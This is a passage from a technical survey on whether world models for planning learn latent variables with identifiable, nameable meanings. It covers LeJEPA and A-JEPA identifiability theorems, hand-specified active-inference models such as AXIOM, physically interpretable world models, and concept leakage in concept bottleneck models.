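Many recent world models use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the latent variables of a later observation without reconstructing the observation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a version called LeJEPA, which trains an encoder to give similar values to successive observations. The training also keeps the latent variables close to a standard Gaussian, so that the encoder can't give every observation the same value.

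They assume that the true factors are independent Gaussians that change according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between successive values and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. They prove that the best possible encoder returns $Qz$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The proof splits the encoder's output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. A part of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$ with its next value, so if $\rho = 0.9$, the linear part has a correlation of 0.9 and the quadratic part only 0.81. Training therefore removes nonlinear distortions. But it has no reason to remove a rotation, because rotated variables are still linear and just as predictable.

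Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and a stable distribution, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the factors are Gaussian. On images of a two-jointed robot arm, the encoder recovered Gaussian joint angles with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95, but the overall $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5 when the angles came from a trained agent's movements, which are closer to what a planner would see.

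Another theorem shows that if costs don't change under rotation, a planner that uses $Qz$ finds the same plans at the same cost as one that uses the true factors. A planner can therefore be optimal even when each of its variables mixes several concepts, so good performance is not evidence that each variable encodes only one.

### How actions can remove the rotation

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove that a JEPA can achieve component-wise recovery if its actions affect the factors in sufficiently different ways. They assume that the environment has $d$ factors, which follow

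$$s_{t,i} = f_i(s_{t-1,\mathrm{pa}_i},\, a_{t-1},\, \epsilon_{t,i}), \qquad x_t = g(s_t)$$

Each factor $s_{t,i}$ depends on its causal parents $\mathrm{pa}_i$ at the previous step, on the last action and on its own independent noise. The factors don't affect one another within a step. The function $g$, which maps the state to an observation, is unknown but smooth and invertible.

An encoder maps each observation to latent variables $z_t$ between 0 and 1, and a transition model $p_\phi$ predicts them. Training minimises

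$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\phi(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big] - \lambda H(z_t)$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction. An encoder could satisfy this term by always giving the same output, so the second term rewards high entropy $H$, which keeps the outputs spread out. Neither term rules out mixtures of concepts, since rotating the outputs need not change their entropy.

The actions must affect the factors in sufficiently different ways. Let $q_i$ be the log probability of factor $i$'s next value. With $d$ factors, the slope and curvature of every $q_i$ with respect to that value give $2d$ numbers for each action. The theorem requires $2d + 1$ actions, one as a baseline and $2d$ others whose lists of numbers, after subtracting the baseline's, are linearly independent. The two coordinates of the cheese therefore require five actions.

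The transition model must also predict each latent variable separately, given the previous state and the action. Let $T_i$ be the function that recovers factor $i$ from the learned variables. For any two learned variables $z_j$ and $z_k$, every action must then satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left[ \Delta q_i' \,\frac{\partial^2 T_i}{\partial z_j\, \partial z_k} + \Delta q_i'' \,\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_j}\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_k} \right] = 0$$

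where $\Delta q_i'$ and $\Delta q_i''$ are the changes in slope and curvature relative to the baseline. There are $2d$ unknown terms made of derivatives of $T$, and $2d$ independent equations, so all the unknowns must be zero. In particular, no factor can depend on two learned variables at once.

For the mixtures $u$ and $v$, $x = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, so the second derivatives are zero and the products of first derivatives are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The equation therefore holds only if every action changes the curvature equally for $x$ and $y$. A single action that makes the cheese's east–west movement less predictable, but not its north–south movement, would rule out this mixture. Ruling out every smooth mixture requires more actions.

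For Gaussian noise, the slope is $-(s_{t,i} - f_i)/\sigma_i^2$ and the curvature is $-1/\sigma_i^2$, where $f_i$ is now the expected value and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance. If actions change only the expected values, the curvatures stay the same and the condition fails, as in Khemakhem and colleagues' exception. It also fails if actions change only the variances, because each factor's slope then changes in proportion to its curvature. Actions must therefore change both the expected value and the variance of each factor. This is a demanding requirement for a real environment, since steering a robot arm left instead of right changes where it goes but not necessarily how precisely it gets there.

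The entropy term also limits when the theorem applies. The theorem assumes $\lambda > 1$, so an encoder that reaches the objective's lower bound must spread its latent variables uniformly over a cube, which makes them independent. But rescaling dependent factors one at a time can't make them independent. If the factors are correlated at any given moment, as they usually are when one influences another, no encoder can reach the bound and the theorem doesn't apply. At $\lambda = 1$ the uniformity requirement disappears, and the proof doesn't seem to need a larger value.

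### How well it works in experiments

Liu and colleagues built a practical version, action-modulated JEPA (A-JEPA). It assumes Gaussian noise whose mean and variance depend on the action, and it replaces the entropy term with a comparison between the actual next state and states from other transitions. They first tested it on simulated systems that meet most of the theorem's assumptions, though the factors influence one another.

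With five factors, MCC rose from 0.857 with five action settings to 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven settings, but recovery was fairly good with fewer and improved gradually as the number grew. MCC stayed between about 0.90 and 0.96 as the number of factors rose from five to ten. It fell when actions could change only the means or only the variances, as the theory predicts. Replacing the Gaussian noise with two other bell-shaped distributions made little difference, but uniform noise lowered MCC more.

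MCC fell from 0.958 to 0.531 when Liu and colleagues removed some of the observed coordinates, so that an observation no longer determined the state. For comparison, an even mixture of five independent factors has a correlation of about 0.45 with each. Recovery also depended heavily on the balance between the two training terms. It peaked when the weight on prediction was about 0.51 and was poor below 0.50.

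The causal graph was harder to recover than the factors. When the factors' MCC was around 0.96, the F1 score for the graph's edges was only about 0.70. F1 combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges found. Most of the edges the model predicted were real, but it missed many others. A variable can therefore have the right meaning while the model is wrong about what affects it.

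Liu and colleagues then compared A-JEPA with two earlier JEPA-style world models, LeWM and PLDM, on images from four control tasks. A-JEPA had the highest MCC on all four. The clearest contrast was on OGB, in which a robot arm moves a cube. A nonlinear probe could predict the state from PLDM's latent variables with an $R^2$ of 0.989, but PLDM's MCC was only 0.485. Together, the variables contained nearly all the information about the state, but individual variables didn't match individual factors. In the runs used to choose the number of latent variables, A-JEPA's MCC was 0.865 on this task, but 0.620 on a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block.

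These image experiments still used labels, because Liu and colleagues chose the number of latent variables partly by MCC, which requires the true factors. The model selection problem that Locatello and colleagues found therefore remains. Liu and colleagues also used more variables than the theorem allows for, such as 14 for seven factors in the cube task. MCC scores only the best match for each factor, so it doesn't measure what the spare variables encode.

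On the two-jointed arm, one variable matched the inner joint with a score of about 0.80, and another matched the outer joint with a score of about 0.89. The learned graph had a link from the inner joint's variable to the outer joint's. Shifting the inner joint's variable and running the model forward moved both parts of the arm in the decoded images, while shifting the outer joint's variable mostly moved the outer part. These results are encouraging but are weak evidence about causal direction. A-JEPA allows links only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so a link between these two could only have run in that direction. Also, the outer part of a real arm moves with the inner joint even if the outer joint stays at the same angle.

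Liu and colleagues trained A-JEPA on three kinds of robot and tested it on two others. Its predictions of its own latent variables still had an $R^2$ above 0.90 after 20 steps, compared with 0.01 and 0.52 for LeWM. A-JEPA's predictions also generally stayed more accurate over many steps on the four control tasks. Liu and colleagues caution that those results show only an association, and that recovering the factors separately doesn't by itself guarantee better predictions.

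### Missing names and untested assumptions

Component-wise recovery does not show which factor each variable encodes. Liu and colleagues point out that the order of A-JEPA's variables is arbitrary, and they could match variables to the arm's two joints only by comparing them with known joint angles. Even after matching, a variable might rise as the angle falls, or follow it on an uneven scale. Recovery should still make labelling much easier, because someone who knows that each variable follows one factor needs only enough labelled examples to identify that factor and work out how the variable's values correspond to it. CITRIS needs less labelling because it ties each group of variables to a known intervention target, which may already have a name.

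The recovered factors may also not be concepts that people have, since the theorems concern the variables in an assumed description of the environment.

Khemakhem, Lippe, Lachapelle and their colleagues also assume, roughly, that an observation determines the state, though they allow for noise. This assumption is especially awkward for planners, because an agent needs beliefs about hidden states when it can't see everything. At the start of the T-maze, the agent sees the same thing whether the cheese is on the left or the right, so no encoder could recover the cheese's position from that observation. The drop in A-JEPA's MCC to 0.531 suggests that incomplete observations are a practical problem as well as a gap in the proofs.

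Researchers can check such assumptions in a simulator, where they know the true factors, but usually not in a real environment. For example, testing whether actions vary enough for Liu and colleagues' theorem requires knowing the probability distributions of the factors that the model is supposed to discover. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and Klindt and colleagues write that researchers can't tell from observations alone whether the true factors are Gaussian.

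Yu-Ren Liu, Biwei Huang and colleagues (2023) consider the conditions for recovering each variable separately often too strict for real tasks. In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, they instead prove the weaker result that a world model can separate four groups of variables, according to whether the agent's actions control them and whether they affect its reward. For a self-driving car, the surrounding vehicles and the weather fall into the same group, since both affect the reward and the car directly controls neither. An explanation based on these groups could show that the car braked because of something outside its control, but not whether that was another vehicle or the rain.

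## What happens when designers write the structure of the latent state?

If data alone may not settle which latent variables a model learns, a designer can write them in by hand. In a hand-specified factored model, the designer decides which factors matter, gives each one its own latent variable, and names the variables and their possible values before any data arrive. In the T-maze, the location $s^1$ has four values and the reward condition $s^2$ has two, and each can follow its own transition rule:

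$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s^1_{t+1} \mid s^1_t, a_t)\; p(s^2_{t+1} \mid s^2_t)$$

The agent's actions change its location but not where the reward is. A single table covering all eight combinations of location and reward condition would need 64 transition probabilities for each action. Two separate tables need 20, and each table has a name. The variables still interact in the likelihood, because what the agent sees in the right arm depends on both its location and the reward condition.

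### Reading explanations off the labels

Albarracin and colleagues consider such labels the main advantage of generative models over black-box systems. Their argument works well in the T-maze, where an auditor only has to look up the variable named "reward condition" and the preferences. But they assume an auditor who already understands these models well.

For other users, Albarracin and colleagues propose a system that reports on its own states. Its generative model has three levels. The lowest selects actions, the middle controls attention and treats the lowest level's beliefs as data, and the top tracks where attention is directed. An interface, possibly a large language model, would describe these states in ordinary sentences. They cite an earlier simulated agent that could report its emotional states, but they report no test of their own architecture.

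Any mistake in the labels would carry over to the interface. If a variable is named "cheese on the right" but tracks something else, the language model would repeat the wrong name in a fluent sentence. The language model could also misdescribe a correctly named variable. Albarracin and colleagues classify large language models as black boxes, and they leave methods for auditing such a system to future research.

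### Three hidden states without clear names

The minimal T-maze of Wilson and colleagues has only three hidden states at the first step, and even these are hard to name. Going left and going right both lead to State 1, in which cheese and a shock are equally likely. Going to the cue leads to State 2 or State 3 with equal probability, and each produces one of the two arrows. Although Wilson and colleagues set these beliefs by hand, they still have to ask what the states mean, and they explain that left and right share a state because both arms are traps.

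The name "in an arm" leaves out a lot about State 1. In State 1, the outcome is a coin toss, although in the maze the cheese has a definite place before the agent moves. State 1 also doesn't record which arm the agent entered or what it found there. Once the agent has found cheese, it expects cheese from then on, a prediction it couldn't make from State 1 alone.

The two versions of the T-maze also show how much information gain can depend on how the hidden state is divided. Entering either arm yields one bit with van Oostrum and colleagues' named reward variable, but zero bits in the minimal version, because State 1 is the only state the agent could be in. Both models can still make the same predictions about the first observation.

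Suppose all three actions have equal utility and a one-step planner picks each with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$. One bit of information gain then doubles an action's weight. The agent would go to the cue half the time with the shared state, but only a third of the time with the named reward variable. The explanation "it went to the cue to learn something" therefore partly reflects how the designer chose to divide up the hidden state.

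### Why a name does not fix a meaning

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into its structure (the latent variables and the causal links between them), its parameters, and the current values of its variables. All three may have to be learned. A designer who writes the structure can name each variable, but what the variable does also depends on the parameters. If the parameters are learned from data, the name may no longer describe what the variable does.

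Suppose a designer gives the T-maze agent a state called "cheese on the right". One set of parameters gives the probability of observing each arrow in that state, and a second set gives the probability of finding cheese in each arm. Now suppose someone changes the maze so that the arrow always points away from the cheese.

If the designer fixes the cheese parameters and lets the agent learn the arrow parameters, the state keeps its meaning. The agent learns that a left arrow goes with "cheese on the right", and the explanation "it went right because it believed the cheese was on the right" remains true.

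If the designer has instead fixed the arrow parameters, a right arrow always puts the agent in the state called "cheese on the right". After some shocks, the agent learns that in this state the cheese is in the left arm. It then goes left and finds the cheese, as the first agent would. But the state now means "the arrow points right" and still has its old name, so an auditor would report that the agent went left because it believed the cheese was on the right.

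If the agent learns both sets of parameters from scratch, the names may be wrong even in the original maze. Swapping the two reward conditions in every table changes no predictions, so either state could come to represent cheese on the right. To keep a name accurate, a designer has to hold fixed the parameters that connect the variable to the thing it is named after.

### Object slots with fixed meanings

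In *AXIOM* (2025), Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues describe an active inference agent whose designers wrote the structure of some latent variables and left the agent to learn others. AXIOM (Active eXpanding Inference with Object-centric Models) learns to play simple arcade games from screen pixels, without neural networks. It organises its latent state into object slots, which are sets of latent variables that are each reserved for one object and all have the same format.

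Each slot $k$ in AXIOM has a continuous state $x^{(k)}$ of ten numbers. Two are for position, three for colour, two for velocity and two for the object's horizontal and vertical extent, while the last counts how long the object has been out of sight. There are also a few discrete variables, such as whether the object is moving. The slot mixture model treats every pixel as coming from one of up to 32 slots. A pixel $y^n$ consists of its two screen coordinates and three colour values, and for a pixel from slot $k$

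$$p(y^n \mid x^{(k)}) = \mathcal{N}\big(A x^{(k)},\; \mathrm{diag}(B x^{(k)}, \sigma_c^{(k)})\big)$$

The matrix $A$ selects the slot's position and colour, which give the average position and colour of its pixels. The matrix $B$ selects the slot's extent, which determines how widely the pixels spread. The variance of their colour is $\sigma_c^{(k)}$. The designers fixed $A$ and $B$, so AXIOM can't change them during learning.

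The variable for horizontal position therefore has its meaning by construction. AXIOM always compares it with the horizontal coordinates of pixels, so training can't turn it into a mixture of position and colour. This guarantees its meaning much more strongly than naming it would. The estimates can still be wrong. If one object partly covers another, the covered object's visible pixels are off-centre, and its estimated position would probably shift when the object in front moves.

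### Learning types, motions and interactions

Three more mixture models predict what the objects will do. A mixture model represents data as coming from several clusters, and AXIOM learns the clusters and how many to use.

The identity mixture model sorts objects into types by their colour and extent. Objects of the same type follow the same rules, so AXIOM doesn't have to learn separately how each car moves.

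The transition mixture model contains up to 500 simple motions. Each motion $l$ predicts an object's next state with a linear rule, $D_l x + b_l$, and all objects share the same set. Heins and colleagues give "ball in free flight" and "paddle moving left" as examples. AXIOM only numbers its motions, and people add such names afterwards.

The recurrent mixture model predicts which motion comes next. It has up to 5,000 clusters, each describing a kind of situation by combining an object's type, position and velocity with the type and relative position of the nearest object, the player's action, the resulting motion and the reward. For example, one cluster might describe a player moving up with a car close on the left, followed by a collision and a reward of −1.

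Each of AXIOM's mixture models adds a cluster when the best existing one fits a new piece of data worse than a set threshold. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries merging pairs of interaction clusters, and keeps a merger if, by its own measure, the model predicts reward and motion no worse than before. For example, it can combine several occasions when a ball hit the bottom of the screen into one general rule that this brings a negative reward. A name given to an interaction cluster may therefore no longer fit after a merger.

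To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of 32 actions, three times each. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward and, with less weight, by how much AXIOM would learn about its interaction clusters. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence.

The designers' contribution and the learned parts are as follows:

| Part of AXIOM | Written by the designers | Learned during play |
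|---|---|---|
| Objects | The ten numbers in each slot, and the link from position, colour and extent to pixels | The number of objects and their current values |
| Types | The use of colour and extent to tell types apart | The types themselves |
| Motion | The linear form of the rules and the amount of noise | The rules and how many there are |
| Interactions | The list of relevant features, such as the nearest object | The clusters that connect these features to motion and reward |

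Only the variables that the designers specified have guaranteed meanings. Each of AXIOM's interaction clusters is designed to represent a combination of circumstances, so it mixes several concepts, although people may still be able to read it as a rule. AXIOM's predictions of reward depend on these clusters.

### What the structure costs in performance

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games that they made for the purpose, with single-coloured objects in simple shapes. They compared it with BBF, which learns how good each action is without a world model, and DreamerV3, which plans with a neural world model. Each system played for 10,000 steps, with ten random seeds per game. These are the average total rewards and standard deviations for six of the games:

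| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six of the ten games and tied for the highest in two, but came last in Drive and Cross. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as the other systems in every game, but this is inconsistent with their own figures.

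The results show that a planner with partly hand-written latent variables can learn quickly when the variables suit its environment. With 100,000 steps, BBF caught up with AXIOM's 10,000-step result in Hunt but not in Gold. The games suit AXIOM's assumptions, which *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes as discrete objects, few interactions and piecewise linear motion, of the kind found in arcade games.

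Adding more knowledge by hand helped further. In one variant, Heins and colleagues tuned the distance at which objects count as interacting, instead of letting AXIOM learn it. The average reward rose in nine of the ten games (from −49 to −22 in Drive, for example), but somebody has to tune the distance for each game.

The most informative explanation of AXIOM's behaviour concerns its poor result in Cross, a game in which the player has to cross an eight-lane road. The player loses a point and returns to the start after each collision. According to Heins and colleagues, AXIOM had merged its safe upward moves into one familiar cluster, so the planner predicted that moving up would provide little new information and that running into different cars would provide more.

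Switching off merging raised the average reward from −68 to −34. Removing the information term from the planner instead raised it to −7, because the agent stopped trying to cross after a few collisions. These tests support the explanation, although the results varied a lot between runs. However, the tests concern a general tendency rather than a single decision, and they changed whole mechanisms of the agent rather than the value of one latent variable.

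### When the objects change colour or shape

Halfway through some runs, Heins and colleagues changed the colours of all the objects and the background. In others, they replaced squares with circles and triangles.

AXIOM coped well with the new shapes, since it generally assigned the changed objects to their old types. This is partly because its two "shape" variables store only horizontal and vertical extent. In AXIOM's representation, a filled circle that just fits inside a square of the same colour differs from the square only in having 25% less variance along each axis.

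Changing the objects' colours caused more trouble. In Explode, the player catches bombs that a bomber drops, and AXIOM had learned one type for each of the three objects. After the change, it created new types for the player and the bomb but assigned the bomber to the player's old type, presumably because the bomber's new colour resembled the player's old one. Anyone who had named this type "the player" would now be wrong. The type had always encoded an appearance, and the name was correct only while no other object shared that appearance with the player. AXIOM's rewards often dropped after the change, then recovered as it relearned how the new types behave.

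Heins and colleagues knew which three numbers represented colour, so they could repair the problem by removing those numbers from the calculation that assigns types. AXIOM then had to rely on extent alone. In Explode, the recoloured objects kept their old dynamics and the change no longer hurt performance. The repair didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where objects with different roles have the same shape. This is good evidence that the colour variables do what their name suggests, because the researchers used the name to predict what removing them would do. It doesn't show that AXIOM is unusually robust, since the new colours had no visible effect on BBF. Heins and colleagues suggest this is because BBF had not yet learned much when the colours changed.

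### How readable is AXIOM?

Heins and colleagues write that people can interpret AXIOM's latent variables and parameters directly, in terms such as shape, colour and position. Apart from the colour repair, their evidence is mainly pictures. For Impact, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, they plot the objects' predicted paths over the next 32 steps and the interaction clusters, with green for expected reward and red for expected punishment. A red cluster at the bottom of the screen marks where the ball goes when the player misses it.

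The plots make sense, and similar ones would be hard to draw from DreamerV3's raw latent state. But Heins and colleagues ran no user study, so it's unknown whether people outside the team could use such plots to predict what AXIOM will do or to notice a mistake. They also argue that merging clusters makes AXIOM's decisions transparent. Having fewer clusters should help, but it isn't evidence that anyone understands the ones that remain.

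A full account of one decision would be long even if every variable were easy to read. AXIOM simulates 512 sequences three times each, with 32 steps per simulation, so it predicts about 49,000 future steps before it acts. A short explanation has to leave out nearly all of these steps, so somebody must decide which ones mattered.

Heins and colleagues acknowledge one main limitation, which is that they engineered AXIOM's basic assumptions about objects. They want future systems to infer such assumptions from data, so that the approach can extend to more complex games such as Minecraft. Doing so could weaken the guarantee that each variable has a known meaning. If a system learned $A$ and $B$ too, nothing would force its first variable to stand for horizontal position, and it would again be unclear what unlabelled data can determine.

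Some newer models already learn more of the connection between named structure and particular environments. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) describes an agent whose model has an abstract level and a concrete level. It keeps several possible mappings between the two and infers which one applies:

$$P(s^1_t \mid o^2_t) = \sum_{z_t} P(s^1_t \mid o^2_t, z_t)\, P(z_t \mid z_{t-1})$$

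Here $o^2_t$ comes from the abstract level, $s^1_t$ is a state at the concrete level, and $z_t$ is the mapping in use. As in AXIOM, the agent adds a new mapping when none of the existing ones explains the data well enough. The same abstract item can therefore refer to different concrete states in different environments, so an observer can't tell what it stands for at a given moment without knowing which mapping the agent is using.

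## Do concept labels keep a variable's meaning fixed?

AXIOM's variable for horizontal position keeps its meaning because the designers fixed the rule that connects it to pixels. Few people could write such a rule for ordinary camera images, so the usual alternative is to let a neural network learn the connection from examples that people or sensors have labelled with the right value. The designers therefore choose what each variable should mean before training, rather than inferring it afterwards. But a label specifies only what a variable must predict. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the variable can still encode other things as well.

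### Labels for physical quantities

In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024, revised November 2025), Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin describe a world model, PIWM, that learns quantities such as position and angle from images. They call a world model physically interpretable if its latent variables correspond to physical quantities and change in physically valid ways. They tested PIWM on Cart Pole, in which a cart balances a pole; Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft; and Donkey Car, a small self-driving race car.

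*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a weaker definition. It requires only that some function translates the latent state into the physical state, and that the translation agrees with how both change over time. The rotated coordinates $u$ and $v$ could meet this definition, because they determine $x$ and $y$. PIWM's training is stricter because it compares particular variables with particular quantities.

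Exact labels are hard to get outside a simulator, so PIWM learns from imprecise ones, an approach called weak supervision. To imitate an unreliable sensor, Mao and colleagues shifted each true value by a random amount, up to $\delta/2$ of the variable's range in either direction. They then drew 50 samples from an interval of width $\delta$ around the shifted value. Training penalises the squared distance between the physical variables $z_p$ and the samples' average $\hat\mu$:

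$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interp}} = \| z_p - \hat\mu \|^2$$

On a track 10 metres long, a $\delta$ of 10% would shift a label by up to half a metre. The shifts average out over many examples, so the best prediction is still the true position. If a real sensor always erred in the same direction, the variable would encode that error too.

Mao and colleagues compared intrinsic and extrinsic encoders. An intrinsic encoder turns the image directly into the latent state, with some variables reserved for physical quantities and the rest for visual details. In an extrinsic encoder, one network compresses the image and another extracts the physical quantities from the compressed version. Both kinds can use either continuous or discrete codes. Discrete codes replace the network's output with the nearest of 512 stored vectors. In the discrete intrinsic encoder, each stored vector includes a fixed point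 on a grid of physical values. In the discrete extrinsic encoder, the stored vectors describe the image, and the physical variables remain continuous.

These are the mean squared errors in recovering the state from an image, for three values of $\delta$:

| Encoder | Donkey Car, 0% | 5% | 10% | Lunar Lander, 0% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, continuous | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
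| Intrinsic, discrete | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Extrinsic, continuous | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Extrinsic, discrete | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The extrinsic encoder with discrete codes did best in five of the six columns. But the errors are measured against the average of the noisy labels, so even a variable that matched the true state exactly would have some error at 5% or 10% noise.

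PIWM predicts the next state using known equations of motion and learns only their unknown parameters, such as mass or friction. It takes two successive states as input to calculate velocities. Over 30 steps, the extrinsic discrete version had the lowest and most stable errors of the extrinsic models, and all versions of PIWM did better than the comparison models. The intrinsic continuous version came close to the best extrinsic models and sometimes beat them.

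The learned parameters were also close to the true ones in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander (for Donkey Car, the true values are unknown). This is fairly good evidence that the variables mean roughly what their names suggest, since a variable that badly mixed position with angle would be unlikely to fit the equations with the right mass and length. Smaller amounts of mixing are still possible, because Mao and colleagues didn't test for them by fixing one factor and varying the others.

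The extrinsic design may even encourage the mixing of visual details into physical variables whose names are unrelated to those details. Its second-stage objective also rewards physical variables from which a decoder can rebuild the compressed image, although the paper's appendix mentions only the labels.

Mao and colleagues write that physically meaningful latent states enable causal explanations, for example that a car slowed down because something blocked its view. Their experiments don't test this. A separate controller, which they trained beforehand, chooses the actions from the images, so PIWM's variables describe and predict the car's movements but don't control them.

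### Making a decision pass through concepts

A concept bottleneck model puts the named variables between the input and the decision. One network predicts a list of concepts $\hat c$ from the input, and a second, called the head, predicts the answer $\hat y$ from those concepts alone. A person who notices a wrong concept can correct it and see how the answer changes. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe several ways to train such a model. In joint training, both networks learn together by minimising

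$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c(\hat c, c) + \mathcal{L}_y(\hat y, y)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the error in the concepts, $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the error in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds a concept layer to a world model for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Each of $k$ concepts has its own vector of $m$ numbers, and another $m$ numbers form a residual for everything the concepts leave out. Both the part of the agent that chooses actions and the world model's prediction networks receive all $m(k+1)$ numbers. The residual is included because people can't realistically list every relevant feature of an environment in advance, but it means that an action may depend on information that no concept labels.

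### Shape and size variables that reveal position

Even without a residual, a named variable can carry information that its name doesn't describe. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a network trained on images of a white sprite (a simple shape) in the centre of a black background, with labels for the sprite's shape and size. The researchers then freeze the network, move the sprite around, and train a second model to tell from the shape and size variables alone whether the sprite is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. The second model does better than chance, so those variables carry some information about position. The first network had never seen a sprite off-centre, so nothing in its training had taught it to ignore position.

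This effect, in which a variable named for one concept carries information about other factors, is called concept leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues and Margeloiu and colleagues were among the first to report it, both in 2021. Marconato and colleagues define it as the extra accuracy that the variables $m$ give in predicting an answer $y$ that should not depend on them, after someone has intervened on the factors that do determine $y$:

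$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid m)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[\log r(y)]$$

Here $q$ is the best predictor that uses the variables and $r$ is the best one that ignores them. If the sprite is equally likely to be near either corner, $r$ gives each corner a probability of 0.5, so its average log probability is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If $q$ is always 75% confident and is right 75% of the time, its average is −0.56, so the leakage is 0.13. The maximum leakage is 0.69, which occurs when shape and size reveal the corner perfectly.

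Marconato and colleagues prove that concept alignment rules out leakage, because an aligned variable doesn't change when someone changes the other factors. They also argue that zero leakage means the variables contain no information about those factors, but the inequality they rely on goes in the opposite direction. Suppose sprites are spread evenly over a square, and the size variable also encodes $v$, the sprite's distance from the diagonal between the two corners. Knowing $v$ doesn't help predict which corner is nearer, so the measured leakage is zero, yet the variable mixes size with position. A low leakage score for one task therefore doesn't show that a variable encodes a single concept.

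### How much information leaks

The extra information may not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. If a concept is either true or false, values of 0.90 and 0.99 both count as "true", so the difference between them can encode something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives the example of a model that is meant to recognise whether a photograph shows a man but uses its "young" variable to store the name of a basketball team.

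Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models on images of 3D shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted the concepts and the answers almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, as a person correcting the model would. The $\lambda = 0.1$ model did as well as a head trained on the true concepts, but the $\lambda = 0.01$ model fell 67 percentage points short. Its head had relied on extra information in the predicted concept values, which the corrections removed.

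To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues calculate how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the entropy of the answer. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and the loss of accuracy under intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For the Oracle Impurity Score, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and that score was also well above zero for models that have no leakage by design.

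*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as $I(y; \hat c \mid c)$, the information about the answer that the predicted concepts provide beyond what all the true concepts together provide. This measure misses some failures that matter for single-concept variables. If the variable for shape also encodes size, another named concept, the true concepts already contain that information and the score stays at zero.

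In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052, meaning that the average concept carried extra information equal to about 5% of the answer's entropy. Two designs that were more flexible scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from one training run per design, so the ranking is tentative.

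Parisini and colleagues found that leakage increased when the labelled concepts didn't contain enough information for the task. When they removed some of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the head was too simple to calculate the answer from the concepts. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Missing concepts are a concern for planners because, outside simple games, a list of named concepts will usually leave out something that affects which action is best.

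### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A leaky variable encodes the right concept along with something else. In a reasoning shortcut, a model satisfies its labels or solves its task with variables that encode the wrong concepts. Suppose a network learns two on-off variables, "cheese on the right" and "agent on the right", from pictures of finished T-maze runs. The only label is whether the agent found the cheese, and the network has a rule that this happens when the two variables match. If the network gets both variables backwards, they still match in the same runs, so it satisfies every label. But an explanation based on its variables would name the wrong arm each time.

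More knowledge can exclude the shortcut. If the network also records the agent's actions and has a rule that "go right" leads to the right arm, the variable for the agent can't be backwards, and the labels then determine the variable for the cheese.

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that relies on this kind of knowledge. It plays grid games in which an agent has to reach a goal, for example by avoiding lava and stepping on a button that opens a door. For each concept and grid cell, a variable between 0 and 1 gives the degree to which the concept is true there. The labels describe only whole runs, such as whether the agent ever stepped on lava. The researchers also wrote a complete set of rules for the game. The planner recognises the concepts in the first image, then uses the rules to search for actions that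 lead to the goal.

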